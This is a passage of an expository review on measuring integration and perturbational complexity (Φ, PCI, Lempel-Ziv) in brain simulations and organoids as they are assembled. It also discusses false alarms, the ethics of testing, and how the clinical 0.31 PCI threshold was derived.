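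A recording of a living brain cannot supply the table of transitions because it contains only the states the brain visited. Filling in the table takes interventions, which means setting every unit to a chosen state and observing what follows. Nobody can do this to a brain, but a modeller can do it in a simulation by writing a state into memory, running one step and reading the result, then repeating the process if the neurons are noisy. Researchers already do this with small networks. For example, *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports Φ for the evolved controllers of simulated creatures, using probabilities obtained by intervention.

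Integrated information is practical to compute only for small networks, because the amount of computing grows exponentially with the number of units. A network of n on-off units has 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten units and a 753-digit number for the 2,500-neuron sheet that Barbero-Castillo's group scored with slice PCI. The numbers of groups, cuts and subsets also grow exponentially. Mayner and colleagues found that the total amount of computing is proportional to n × 53ⁿ, so each added unit multiplies the worst case by more than 53. On 32 processor cores, a ring of three gates took about 1 second, a ring of five 16 seconds and a ring of seven 2.75 hours. Mayner and colleagues give a practical limit of 10 to 12 units. Special assumptions about a network can raise that limit, and *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019)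 puts the largest systems under study at 20 to 30 units.

More computing power would not be enough to compute Φ for realistic neurons. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system because the theory does not define it for one. The calculation treats all states as equally likely beforehand, which makes no sense for a quantity such as membrane voltage that varies continuously without fixed limits. It also assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, but brain activity violates this assumption at the scales on which researchers usually model it.

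Both objections apply only partly to a digital simulation. It stores each voltage with finite precision, and its full stored state determines its next step. But a neuron then has billions of possible states instead of two. Grouping the voltages into a few levels reduces this number, but a neuron's current level is then usually not enough to predict its next one, so the second objection applies again. The result would also describe only the simulated network, whereas integrated information theory assigns consciousness to physical hardware.

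#### A proof for networks of any size

In October 2026, Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, got past the computing limit by proving a result instead of calculating one. The network is a ring of on-off units. Each looks at itself and the next two units clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of those three are on. Mayeux proved, with every step checked by computer, that when all units are on, the Φ of version 4.0 is at least

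2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

for any ring of eight or more units whose size is not a multiple of three. (⌊N²/8⌋ means N²/8 rounded down.) The guaranteed minimum is 8.8 for 13 units, about 27 million for 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. Mayeux also proved that the whole ring has more system integrated information than any part of it, so the theory would count the ring as a single subject.

Each unit has three inputs whatever the ring's length. Growth with size is therefore a much more serious problem for Φ than for total correlation, at least in this kind of network. Mayeux adds that networks whose Φ grows at very different rates can look almost the same within the computable range, because networks that small have no room for the structures that cause rapid growth. A reassuring value from a ten-neuron fragment is therefore weak evidence about the circuit it will join.

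The definition of Φ is also still changing, so a value can be interpreted only if the version of the theory is known. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses Mayner's program with settings labelled as a 2026 version of IIT 4.0, and *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) computes measures from versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0.

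### Substitutes for Φ

Researchers use substitute measures of integration for larger networks. Barrett and colleagues prefer to call these "proxies" rather than approximations, since an approximation comes with a limit on how wrong it can be. They compare using a proxy to using a country's gross domestic product as a stand-in for its standard of living.

Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classifies measures of integration by how they split a system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. These choices give 420 combinations, of which a handful meet a few basic requirements.

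#### Six estimates on the same networks

Mediano and colleagues compared five proxies and causal density on simulated networks of two and eight units. Each unit's next value was a weighted sum of the current values plus Gaussian noise, so they could calculate most of the estimates from formulas. They varied the strength of the connections, the wiring and how much noise the units shared. To keep the comparison fair, they considered only splits of the network into equal halves and used the one with the lowest value.

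| Estimate | What it calculates | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | How well the whole predicts its own future, minus how well the parts predict theirs | Erratic, and negative when units were strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | How much splitting the network adds to uncertainty about its past | Mostly followed shared noise |
| Geometric Φ | Distance to the closest model without connections between the parts | Mostly followed connection strength |
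| Decoder-based Φ | Information lost when a decoder ignores the links between the parts | Rose with connection strength, fell with shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the future that the parts carry only jointly | Rose with connection strength, fell with shared noise |
| Causal density | Average directed influence between units | Rose with connection strength, fell with shared noise |

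The last three behaved as an integration estimate should, although synergy rose slightly with shared noise in one eight-unit network. Stochastic interaction fails because it equals whole-minus-sum Φ plus the total correlation between the parts. The unconnected Gaussian units in the earlier example would therefore have a positive stochastic interaction that grows with their number. For a hundred units split into two halves, it would be 0.91 bits.

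The estimates agreed better when Mediano and colleagues ranked six kinds of wiring. A one-way ring came first on four of the six estimates and second on the other two, and a fully connected network came last on all of them. Most neuroscientists would expect a different order. A ranking of the same networks by how "small-world" they are (densely clustered, with a few long-range shortcuts, as brains tend to be) had a correlation of about −0.4 with several of the estimates.

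#### Comparison with exact Φ

Mediano and colleagues had no exact values of Φ, so they could not say which estimate was closest to it. Nilsen and colleagues calculated Φ (version 3.0) exactly in all 61,224 states of 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units, and compared the results with two kinds of shortcut.

The first kind of estimate simplifies the exact calculation. One shortcut tries only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, and another ignores any constraints that appear only after a cut. Both gave values that correlated with exact Φ at above 0.99, but they barely increase the size of system that can be analyzed. In tests by Mayner and colleagues, the single-unit shortcut reduced the seven-gate calculation from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes, and its computing time still grows exponentially with system size.

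The second kind works from a record of the network's activity and can handle much larger systems. None of these measures tracked Φ in a particular state. Their rank correlations with the highest Φ a network reached in any state were 0.82 for decoder-based Φ, 0.72 for Lempel-Ziv complexity and 0.54 for stochastic interaction. Part of this agreement came from easy cases, the networks with a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1. When Nilsen and colleagues removed them, the correlation fell to 0.70 for decoder-based Φ and 0.62 for Lempel-Ziv complexity.

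Networks with low scores on decoder-based Φ and Lempel-Ziv complexity had low Φ, but networks with high scores had Φ values ranging from low to high. These two measures would therefore help a builder rule out circuits with high Φ, but they are less useful for detecting them. The result also comes from conditions that favour Lempel-Ziv complexity. Noise can raise Lempel-Ziv complexity on its own, but these networks had none, and the researchers started them from every possible state.

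The wiring diagram alone does not determine how integrated a ring is. The one-way ring that topped most of Mediano's rankings typically has a Φ of exactly 1 in Nilsen's networks, lower than that of many other small networks. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the proxies overrate rings because they cut connections in both directions at once. Exact Φ cuts one direction at a time, which is enough to break a ring. Mayeux's rings have a very large Φ, but their units follow a different rule, each unit reads three units instead of one, and the proof uses version 4.0.

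### Finding the weakest link in a larger network

Most of these proxies still require a search for the split that loses the least information. Twenty units can be split into two parts in 524,287 ways, and thirty units in 536,870,911 ways (Toker and Sommer, 2019, *Information integration in large brain networks*). If more than two parts are allowed, even 12 units can be split in over four million ways.

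Toker and Sommer estimated the weakest split instead of searching every possible one. They calculated the correlations between all units, used spectral clustering to divide the units into two weakly linked groups of similar size, and computed geometric Φ across that division. They repeated this with different cut-offs for ignoring weak correlations and kept the lowest Φ. In simulated networks of 14 and 16 units, small enough for a full search, the estimate matched the true weakest split in 95 cases out of 100.

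The method was tested on networks of 50 to 300 units that had been cut in half, so the correct split was known. On average, the integration value across the guessed split was within 0.001 of the value across the real cut, on a scale adjusted for the size of the halves. The guessed split closely resembled the real one in 37 of 40 networks of 50 units, but in only 10 of 40 networks of 300. Builders of emulations could therefore trust the estimated value more than the estimated location of the split. The test was also easy, because the severed halves had no connections between them to complicate the estimate, while two newly joined pieces of an emulation would have some.

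True geometric Φ is zero in a severed network, but the estimates were above zero because the recordings were finite. Extrapolating to unlimited data brought them closer to zero. To detect a small rise after joining two circuits, a modeller would first need to know the estimate for the unconnected circuits, which is easy to measure in a simulation.

Toker and Sommer's faster method also let them compare integration across networks with different wiring. Geometric Φ was high in networks with short paths between units and low in strongly modular ones. This conflicts with the rewiring experiments that raised neural complexity and produced modular networks. It also seems inconsistent with Mediano and colleagues' results for the same estimate, which was highest in the ring, where paths are long, and lowest in the fully connected network, where they are as short as possible. The discrepancy may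 arise because the networks differed in size and dynamics, and because Mediano and colleagues held overall connection strength fixed, so each added connection weakened the others. Whatever the explanation, tuning an emulation to keep one integration estimate low might raise another.

Virmani and Nagaraj avoid the search. They drive one unit at a time, first with a random sequence and then with a constant one, and measure how much harder the rest of the network's output is to compress in the random case. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of units, and the method suits simulations, where any unit can be driven at will. On networks of three to five gates, it ranked the networks in much the same order as average Φ did. But because it isolates one unit at a time, it is poorly suited to finding a weak connection between two large halves of a network.

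### Estimates on models of whole nervous systems

In *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network*, Antonopoulos, Fokas and Bountis (2015) estimated integration in a simulated *C. elegans* neural network. They used the wiring of 277 of the worm's 302 neurons and gave each neuron equations that produce spikes and bursts. They sorted the neurons into six communities, averaged the activity within each, and calculated Φ_AR from the six resulting signals. Φ_AR is a version of whole-minus-sum Φ that relies on linear prediction.

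Φ_AR peaked at about 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which algorithm had defined the communities. The values were high when all six communities were strongly synchronised, or when some were synchronised and the rest were not. When the researchers calculated Φ_AR from the neurons' fast ion current instead of their voltage in the same simulation, it peaked at about 0.09 and at different connection strengths. Antonopoulos and colleagues suggest that higher values could be read as more consciousness. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from six averaged signals, a model that ignores the direction of every connection, and a type of estimate that Mediano and colleagues later found erratic. The link with synchrony is another reason for doubt, since a network that fires in unison has little differentiation.

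A study cited in *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) reports that the structure of integrated information in living fruit flies collapses when anaesthesia removes conscious arousal.

The largest attempt used a human wiring map of 998 nodes and about 28,000 connections, the same number of nodes as in the map that Gaglioti and colleagues later stimulated. *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* (2018) reports that this network, with simplified linear dynamics, integrated more information than a randomly rewired one with the same connection weights. According to Arsiwalla and Verschure's *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network* (2016), the method can handle this many nodes because it treats every node as a separate part and skips the search for the division that loses the least information. It therefore gives the largest possible loss of information instead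 of the smallest.

That makes the calculation fast, and Mediano and colleagues note that the result is a valid upper limit for stochastic interaction. But two unconnected brains analysed together would also get a high score, because each is integrated within itself. Such an estimate can show that a simulation contains a lot of interaction somewhere, but not whether two parts of it have become one system.

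## Tracking the measures while a simulation is built up from pieces

Joining two simulated circuits raises the question of whether they have become one system. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that computes PCI, Lempel-Ziv complexity or an integration estimate at successive stages while a simulated circuit grows from parts. In the nearest computational work, a 2024 study, Gaglioti and colleagues started with a whole-brain model, silenced parts of it and scored what was left.

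### Proposals that come close

Emulation ethics has mostly dealt with finished emulations. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, roughly that we should treat an emulation as if it could have the mental life of the animal it copies. He also argues, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that it is better to assume that emulated people have feelings and rights, even if we doubt it. The principle is less helpful for a half-built emulation. A patch of simulated cortex corresponds to a slice in a dish and a complete emulation corresponds to an animal, but the principle gives no guidance on where between the two the treatment should change.

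Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, discuss building a brain model by simulating its components and then combining them. They note that a modeller can record everything in a simulation and change any parameter, which would make monitoring easy. They also warn that the brain's components change their properties as they interact, so a model of one component does not reliably predict how it will behave once combined with the others. That is a good reason to measure at every stage, but they focus on helping patients and do not propose monitoring.

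Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. If a measure rose as circuits were joined, that might be a reason to classify the simulation as an investigation priority.

The closest proposal comes from research on lab-grown brain organoids. Researchers can join organoids that resemble different brain regions into "assembloids". Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, argues that researchers could use PCI to assess how integrated the activity becomes as assembloids progress, and how much each region contributes. He expects PCI to need finer tools than electrodes and magnetic coils, perhaps light to stimulate the neurons and calcium imaging to record them. The idea builds on an earlier suggestion by Lavazza and Marcello Massimini, described in *Human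 cerebral organoids and consciousness*, that integrated information theory could offer a way to measure consciousness in organoids.

*Beyond mimicry* (2026) extends PCI to computers, proposing to flip bits in a digital system's registers, or send timed current pulses into brain-like chips, and compress the response. It treats high, organised complexity that increases with task demands as clear evidence of consciousness-related processing, which goes well beyond what anyone has shown for PCI outside living brains. Because the scheme assesses whole systems, it does not address the problems that arise when the system changes size between measurements.

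### What happens when living networks join or develop

Osaki, Duenki and colleagues (2024), in *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, did something much like staged assembly with living tissue. They placed pairs of organoids in a chip, connected by a narrow channel, and let axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, grow through it. In the first week the two organoids fired independently. Within about two weeks a bundle of axons had formed, and the organoids were producing bursts of activity together.

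A connected pair has about twice as many cells as one organoid, so the researchers used single organoids and pairs fused directly, without an axon bundle, as controls. The connected pairs burst more often and less regularly than either control. When the researchers silenced the bundle with light, shared bursts fell from about 0.65 per second to zero, then came back as soon as the light went off. Individual spikes increased while the bundle was silent, so the amount of firing would have been a misleading sign of integration. Osaki and colleagues did not calculate PCI, and by "complex" they mean features such as irregular bursts and a richer mix of rhythms.

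Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) found, in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, that an integration estimate need not rise steadily. They stimulated cultured neurons through 32 electrodes in 100 sessions over about 14 hours, using patterns that depended on two hidden signals. The neurons' responses gradually came to distinguish the signals. For each session, they estimated how much information pairs of electrodes carried only jointly, and used these estimates to find the most integrated group of electrodes.

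The estimate rose early and then fell or levelled off at a lower value, and the integrated group grew and shrank similarly. The pattern was much the same whether the researchers divided the activity into steps of 1 or 64 milliseconds. Their mathematical model suggests that connections might develop first and responses stabilise afterwards. These networks were learning, with no neurons being added. Still, a falling estimate late in construction could mean that a network has settled down, so it is not necessarily a sign that the network is less developed.

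Colombi and colleagues calculated PCI only in mature cultures, so their study does not show how PCI changes as a network grows.

### A monitoring procedure

Nobody has tracked these measures while assembling a simulation, so this section is an analysis. Most of the steps adapt methods that researchers have used separately, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Choose the channels, sampling rate, response window and stimulus before construction starts. When a new piece arrives, leave the old channels in place, add channels for the new piece and calculate two scores. The score on the old channels shows whether the original piece responds differently now, for example because activity comes back to it from the new piece. The score on all the channels shows whether the response has spread.

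2. Run the network with and without the pulse, starting from the same saved state and using the same random numbers, and repeat this with many random seeds. Each neuron needs its own stream of random numbers. If they all draw from one stream, a single extra spike or neuron can shift every later draw, and the two runs will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the pulse. Subtract one run from the other and average the differences over the seeds. The usual significance threshold, based on activity before the pulse, is useless here because the two runs are identical until then. The modeller can instead swap the labels "pulse" and "no pulse" at random within each pair, average again, and see how large a difference chance produces.

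3. Repeat the test at a fixed number of sites and in several network states, from a slow oscillation to wake-like activity. Breyton and colleagues likewise sampled many sites and starting states.

4. Strengthen the connections between the pieces gradually, from zero to their final value. In whole-brain models, the response to a stimulus peaked at an intermediate coupling, so a test at the final strength alone could miss the peak.

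5. Score comparison versions with the same neurons and channels. One version has no connections between the pieces. Cutting connections also removes input, though, which can push each piece into a different state, much as Osaki's organoids fired more when their bundle was silent. A second version therefore replays to each piece the spikes that the other piece sent during the run without a pulse. Each piece gets its normal input, but the effects of the pulse cannot pass between them. A third version keeps the number and strength of the connections and reassigns them at random.

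6. Flag the stage if the joined network scores higher than the cut and replay versions by more than the score normally varies. Colombi and colleagues estimated normal variation by comparing the first and second halves of their stimulation sessions before they added any drug, and counted changes in an electrode's response of up to 20 per cent as ordinary. A modeller can do the same by scoring two halves of the seeds separately. If the randomly rewired version shows the same rise, the cause is the amount of coupling and not the particular wiring.

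This procedure takes a lot of computing. Ten sites, three network states, 100 seeds and four versions of the network require 12,000 runs with a pulse. The runs without a pulse add only 900, because all the sites can share them and the replay version can reuse those of the joined network. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds of computing per simulated second. At that speed, if each run covers one second of activity, the runs for one stage at one coupling strength would take nearly five days. Builders of large simulations would need to reduce this, perhaps by running the full procedure only when a few quick trials suggest a change.

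Some of these runs may be needed anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard ways to evaluate emulations and call for tests that include responses to controlled disturbances. A builder who stimulates a model to check it against real tissue could calculate PCI from the same recordings.

### A worked example

A calculation shows why the comparison versions matter. Suppose a patch of simulated cortex responds to a pulse with a grid of 1,000 entries, 30 per cent of them ones, and its PCI is 0.40. The entropy term H is 0.881 and log₂ 1,000 is 9.97, so the grid must contain about 35 chunks.

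The builder now adds a second patch of the same size, with no connections to the first, and records both while stimulating only the first. The second patch has its own activity, but that activity does not depend on the pulse, so it averages out and leaves 1,000 zeros. The combined grid has 2,000 entries, the share of ones falls to 15 per cent, and H falls to 0.610. The block of zeros adds one or two chunks, depending on how the program reads the grid. With two,

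PCI = 37 × 10.97 / (2,000 × 0.610) ≈ 0.33

The first patch has not changed. PCI fell because the formula compares the grid with a random one that has the same size and the same number of ones. Three hundred ones scattered at random over 1,000 entries make about 88 chunks, and over 2,000 entries they make about 111, so the same response now looks simpler by comparison. Adding more silent patches would lower PCI further, to about 0.30 with two unconnected patches beside the first and 0.25 with nine.

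Now suppose the builder connects the two patches, and the pulse starts to reach the second. A tenth of the second patch's entries become ones, which add 15 chunks, and PCI is now 0.38. The right comparison is with the unconnected pair, which scored 0.33, so the connection has raised the score by 0.05. Comparing it with the 0.40 of the first patch alone would wrongly suggest that joining the patches had slightly reduced complexity.

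Lempel-Ziv complexity behaves differently because no averaging removes the second patch's activity. Suppose the first patch's spontaneous activity also gives a grid with 30 per cent ones and a score of 0.40. If the unconnected second patch has similar activity, it adds up to 35 chunks, or somewhat fewer if some of its patterns have already occurred in the first patch, and the pair scores between 0.40 and 0.44. If the second patch fires at random at the same rate, it adds roughly 85 chunks and the score rises to about 0.75.

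| Arrangement | Share of ones | Chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch alone, PCI | 30% | 35 | 0.40 |
| Unconnected pair, pulse to the first, PCI | 15% | 37 | 0.33 |
| Connected pair, pulse to the first, PCI | 20% | 50 | 0.38 |
| Unconnected pair, pulse to both, PCI | 30% | Up to 70 | Up to 0.44 |
| Unconnected pair, similar spontaneous activity, Lempel-Ziv | 30% | Up to 70 | Up to 0.44 |
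| Unconnected pair, second patch random, Lempel-Ziv | 30% | About 120 | About 0.75 |

Adding an unconnected patch therefore lowers PCI and can nearly double Lempel-Ziv complexity, although integration between the patches is zero in both cases.

### False alarms

Random activity is the most likely cause of false alarms from measures of spontaneous activity. If builders feed each new piece random input, the simulation gains noise sources at every stage. PCI is safer if the pulse goes to only one piece. If it goes to both, as in the fourth row of the table, two separate patches can score higher than one.

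A higher firing rate can cause a similar problem. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* (2016) reports that complexity in cultured networks depended mainly on how fast neurons fired and on the shape of their cascades of activity, rather than on the precise timing of spikes between neurons. Joining two circuits usually gives each of them more input, so they fire more, and a rise in a complexity measure may reflect the extra firing. The replay version of the network is the best check because it gives each piece its usual input.

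Short records inflate both PCI and Lempel-Ziv complexity. They are a particular danger during assembly because each simulated second takes more computation as the network grows, which tempts builders to simulate fewer seconds. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues found in slices that using too few pulses also raises PCI. If a builder halved the number of pulses at the same stage as adding a new piece, the piece would seem to have raised complexity.

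Integration estimates can also be falsely high. Total correlation already grows with the number of units, and it will rise sharply if a builder assembles a network from copies of one tested column but forgets to give each copy different random numbers, because the copies will then fire identically without any connection between them. Lempel-Ziv complexity would hardly increase when the second copy is added, provided the program reads one copy after the other, since the second copy's patterns repeat those of the first. A large disagreement between the two measures would therefore be a useful hint of this kind of error.

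### Misses

Dilution can hide a real increase, as in the worked example, but comparing against a version of the same size corrects for it. Misses caused by the network's state are harder to deal with.

An isolated piece of cortex tends to settle into a slow oscillation and score low, but slices and the simulated patch both scored higher once activated. A low score from an isolated piece may therefore reflect its missing inputs more than its wiring. Growth alone might not raise the score either. *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns* (2006) followed cortical cultures as they developed and found that bursts across the whole electrode array came to dominate the activity of every dense culture. Such bursts usually lower PCI if they are uniform.

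Suppose a builder has ten pieces, each of which scores low in its own slow oscillation, and then connects an eleventh that sends steady excitation to the others. All of them might leave the slow oscillation together. The score would rise sharply, but only once the wake-like network was already running. In the whole-brain model, PCI dropped suddenly as adaptation increased, which suggests that such changes can be abrupt. Even after measuring at every stage, the builder would have had no warning unless they had also tested the pieces in an activated state.

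PCI can also miss effects with unusual timing. When Osaki and colleagues sent repeated light pulses to the axon bundle, the organoids took about 80 seconds to start following the rhythm. PCI treats each pulse as a separate trial, so it would not pick up an effect that builds over dozens of pulses. This effect may depend on changes within the neurons or their connections, and the largest current simulations leave out changes in connections. But spontaneous bursts also spread from one organoid to the other with varying delays, often 100 to 200 milliseconds and sometimes almost none. If a pulse in one simulated piece sets off a burst in another at a different moment each time, averaging across trials will blur or remove the response. Scoring single runs as well as averages could help detect these bursts, but would let in more noise.

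### Testing a circuit may mean waking it

A builder has to activate a sleep-like circuit to find out how it responds to activation. But monitoring was meant to warn the builder before the simulation entered a state that might involve experience, and wake-like activity is the most obvious candidate. The test might therefore cause suffering if the circuit can suffer.

Lavazza faces a similar problem with organoids. He thinks it would be ethically very questionable to manipulate human organoids that researchers suspect are partly conscious. He suggests that they might use organoids from other primates instead, but notes that those could also become conscious and feel pain. Researchers could likewise start by emulating simpler animals, but the same objection applies.

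Keeping the tests short could reduce the risk. In the procedure above, the fully joined network spends about 18 minutes of simulated time in each state, because ten sites and 100 seeds require 1,000 one-second runs with a pulse and 100 without. A 300-millisecond window, as in people, would reduce this to under six minutes. The builder could also let the network settle into the wake-like state once, save it, and start every run from there, or begin with ten seeds and stop if the result is already clear. It is hard to say how much the shorter exposure would reduce the risk, because restarts from one saved state repeat nearly the same moment, and people disagree about whether repeating an experience makes it worse.

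Another reply is to activate the circuit only partially. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues' results in slices suggest that intermediate states exist, since arousal chemicals alone ended the slow oscillation but left the activity partly synchronised. In the simulated patch, a modeller could reduce the potassium leak current by a tenth at a time and stop at the first clear rise in PCI. This is probably the most useful of the replies, but it depends on the steps being small enough. If PCI stays flat and then jumps, the modeller will have no warning before overshooting.

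A builder could also judge a circuit by its wiring without running it. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* quotes a precautionary rule that society should take proportionate measures to regulate research on an organoid if it contains structures that are sufficient for conscious experience according to any serious and credible theory. The article objects that nearly all such theories rest on data from adult, neurotypical people who can report their experiences, so similarity to their brains may be a poor guide for other systems. This objection is weaker for an emulation of an adult human brain, which copies the kind of brain the theories describe, and stronger for an emulation of a fly brain.

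Wiring has an advantage over PCI because it does not change when the circuit enters a sleep-like state. We can also answer some simple questions from a wiring map without running the simulation. For example, a new piece that receives signals from the old one but sends none back cannot affect the old one's activity. But wiring only shows what might be possible, so a rule based on it alone would probably flag many circuits that never do anything of interest.

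How much the dilemma matters depends on the builder's plans. A builder who intends to run the finished emulation awake for hours adds little risk by first testing it awake for a few minutes, and may learn enough to stop. There is much more reason to avoid the test if the simulation will be kept permanently in a sleep-like state, for instance to study slow waves. It then makes more sense to treat the circuit as potentially sentient without testing it, and to guard against accidental activation. Virtual painkillers, which Sandberg suggested to Live Science, could also serve as a precaution during tests.

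The risk is also probably lower for small circuits, so builders have good reason to do most of their wake-like testing early. Researchers have already run a patch of 2,500 simulated neurons in a wake-like state, and no one objected. Testing pairs of these patches, then groups of four and eight, would show how quickly PCI changes with size and coupling before builders have to decide whether to run a much larger circuit in a wake-like state.

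## How the human threshold was set and whether it applies to a simulation

A builder who tests circuits as they grow will want to know which PCI values should cause concern. The obvious yardstick is the clinical threshold of 0.31, which researchers set using data from people, most of whom could say afterwards whether they had been experiencing anything.

### Where 0.31 came from

In Casali's 2013 study, researchers made 110 recordings from 32 healthy, awake volunteers. They made another 42 from 24 of these people during deep sleep, or after enough midazolam, propofol or xenon that the volunteers no longer responded to gentle shaking. The researchers then scored 20 patients with severe brain injuries.

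Patients in a vegetative state (also called unresponsive wakefulness) open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show some signs, and those who have emerged from that state can communicate again. Locked-in patients are aware but almost completely paralysed, and the two in this study could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

| Group | People | PCI range | Mean |
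|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Healthy, deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Healthy, midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Healthy, propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Healthy, xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
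| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

The threshold, 0.31, is the highest value that any volunteer reached while unconscious. No fully awake volunteer scored below 0.44, so any cut-off from 0.31 to 0.44 would have separated the two conditions equally well. The low end of that range is preferable because a cut-off in the middle, at about 0.375, would have classified some recordings from minimally conscious patients as unconscious.

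The highest reading in a vegetative state was 0.31 and the lowest in a minimally conscious state was 0.32. Barbero-Castillo's group saw a shift nearly as large as this gap in ferret slices just by giving 30 pulses instead of 15.

Casali called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for a larger, independent test. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, assembled a benchmark group of 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. They found a cut-off that separated conscious from unconscious conditions in this group without error. Breyton and colleagues give its value as 0.31, the same as the edge of Casali's range.

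The researchers chose the cut-off on the same benchmark group they used to measure its accuracy, so its perfect accuracy in that group is limited evidence of how well it works. They then applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients who had played no part in setting it, which was a fairer test. It classed 36 of them (94.7 per cent) as conscious.

### Reports as the standard

Casali and colleagues classed anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious because they had stopped responding. This is a weak standard, since people can dream vividly even when nobody can rouse them. Casarotto and colleagues instead relied on people's later reports, which let them include states in which a person is conscious but cut off from the outside world.

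Reports can also mislead, because a volunteer who reports no experience on waking may have had one and forgotten it. This is a particular concern with midazolam, which impairs memory and produced the highest average among Casali's unconscious volunteers. But the cut-off depends little on midazolam. Leaving out both the midazolam and the xenon recordings would lower the highest unconscious value from 0.31 to 0.30.

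Ketamine is the most useful case because people given it can be unresponsive and still have experiences. Breyton and colleagues analysed recordings from 15 volunteers, all of whom became unresponsive under anaesthesia. Only the five given ketamine described vivid, dream-like experiences afterwards. Their PCI stayed above 0.31, as in waking, while the xenon and propofol groups scored lower. *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, published in July 2026, reports that PCI separated people who described an experience from those who did not without error. The two articles appear to use the same recordings, so they amount to one experiment.

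The experiment was small, and everyone on ketamine reported an experience while nobody on xenon or propofol did, so PCI might be responding to some other effect of ketamine. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* acknowledges that the grouping by conscious state is not independent of the drug. A better test would compare people who dreamed with people who did not under the same drug.

#### Psilocybin

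Results with psilocybin show that PCI does not measure how intense or unusual an experience is. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers took 15 or 20 mg of the drug on one day and a placebo on another, two weeks apart, without knowing which was which. On psilocybin, they scored higher on ten of eleven questionnaire scales, including imagery, disembodiment and bliss, but neither PCI nor PCI-ST changed significantly.

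Psilocybin raised the Lempel-Ziv complexity of participants' spontaneous brain activity, but only with their eyes closed. Closing the eyes lowered complexity on placebo but not on psilocybin. When the researchers compared each channel with a scrambled version that had the same power at every frequency, the effect remained in only a few scattered channels. Since psilocybin also weakened the theta and alpha rhythms (roughly 4 to 12 cycles per second), much of the rise probably reflects weaker rhythms rather than richer interaction between brain areas.

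An earlier study of low-dose ketamine had also found higher spontaneous complexity and stable PCI. In the psilocybin volunteers, neither measure correlated at 0.5 or more with any questionnaire scale. A builder therefore has no reason to think that a simulation with a PCI of 0.60 has a richer inner life than one with a PCI of 0.45, even if the human scale applied to both.

### Patients who cannot confirm the result

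The threshold is most useful for patients who cannot report whether they are conscious, but its accuracy is also hardest to establish in these patients. Casarotto and colleagues found high PCI in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, with values similar to those of the conscious benchmark group. They suggest that these 9 patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express.

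*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a 2020 replication on 24 new patients, found PCI above the cut-off in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, by Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, found that PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient, including some whose resting EEG consisted mainly of slow waves.

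*Thermodynamics of consciousness* reports on the newest cohort, 17 patients with strokes or head injuries. Every patient who showed signs of awareness had a higher PCI than every patient who did not. Chance could explain this in a sample this small, but the share of unresponsive patients with high PCI has now ranged from about a third to possibly none across cohorts.

The same article covers nine patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. All the unresponsive patients scored at the bottom of the scale, and their EEG was often too weak for PCI to rank them. The main finding therefore applies only to brains that can still produce a measurable response.

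Unresponsive patients cannot report whether they are conscious, so high scores among them could be correct or could be false positives. Later outcomes provide some indirect evidence. According to the 2026 expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, PCI-ST helps predict which patients will recover consciousness, and patients with higher starting values respond better to treatment with repeated magnetic pulses. But a less damaged brain would probably both recover better and score higher, whether or not the patient was conscious during the test.

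Doctors can still judge these patients by analogy with the benchmark group, because the patients' brains, though injured, are also human. Nobody can ask a simulated patch of cortex whether it is conscious either, and it has no benchmark group.

### New electrodes and new scales

Researchers who changed the measurement method did not keep the 0.31 cut-off. The first big change was PCI-ST, which needed its own cut-off. According to EBRAINS, it was validated on 108 healthy people and 108 patients, a larger group than Casali's. The 2026 expert review puts its sensitivity at 91.9 per cent, slightly below that of the original index. Later work found that PCI-ST performed best on activity between 9 and 12 cycles per second, so the choice of frequency band also affects how well it classifies patients.

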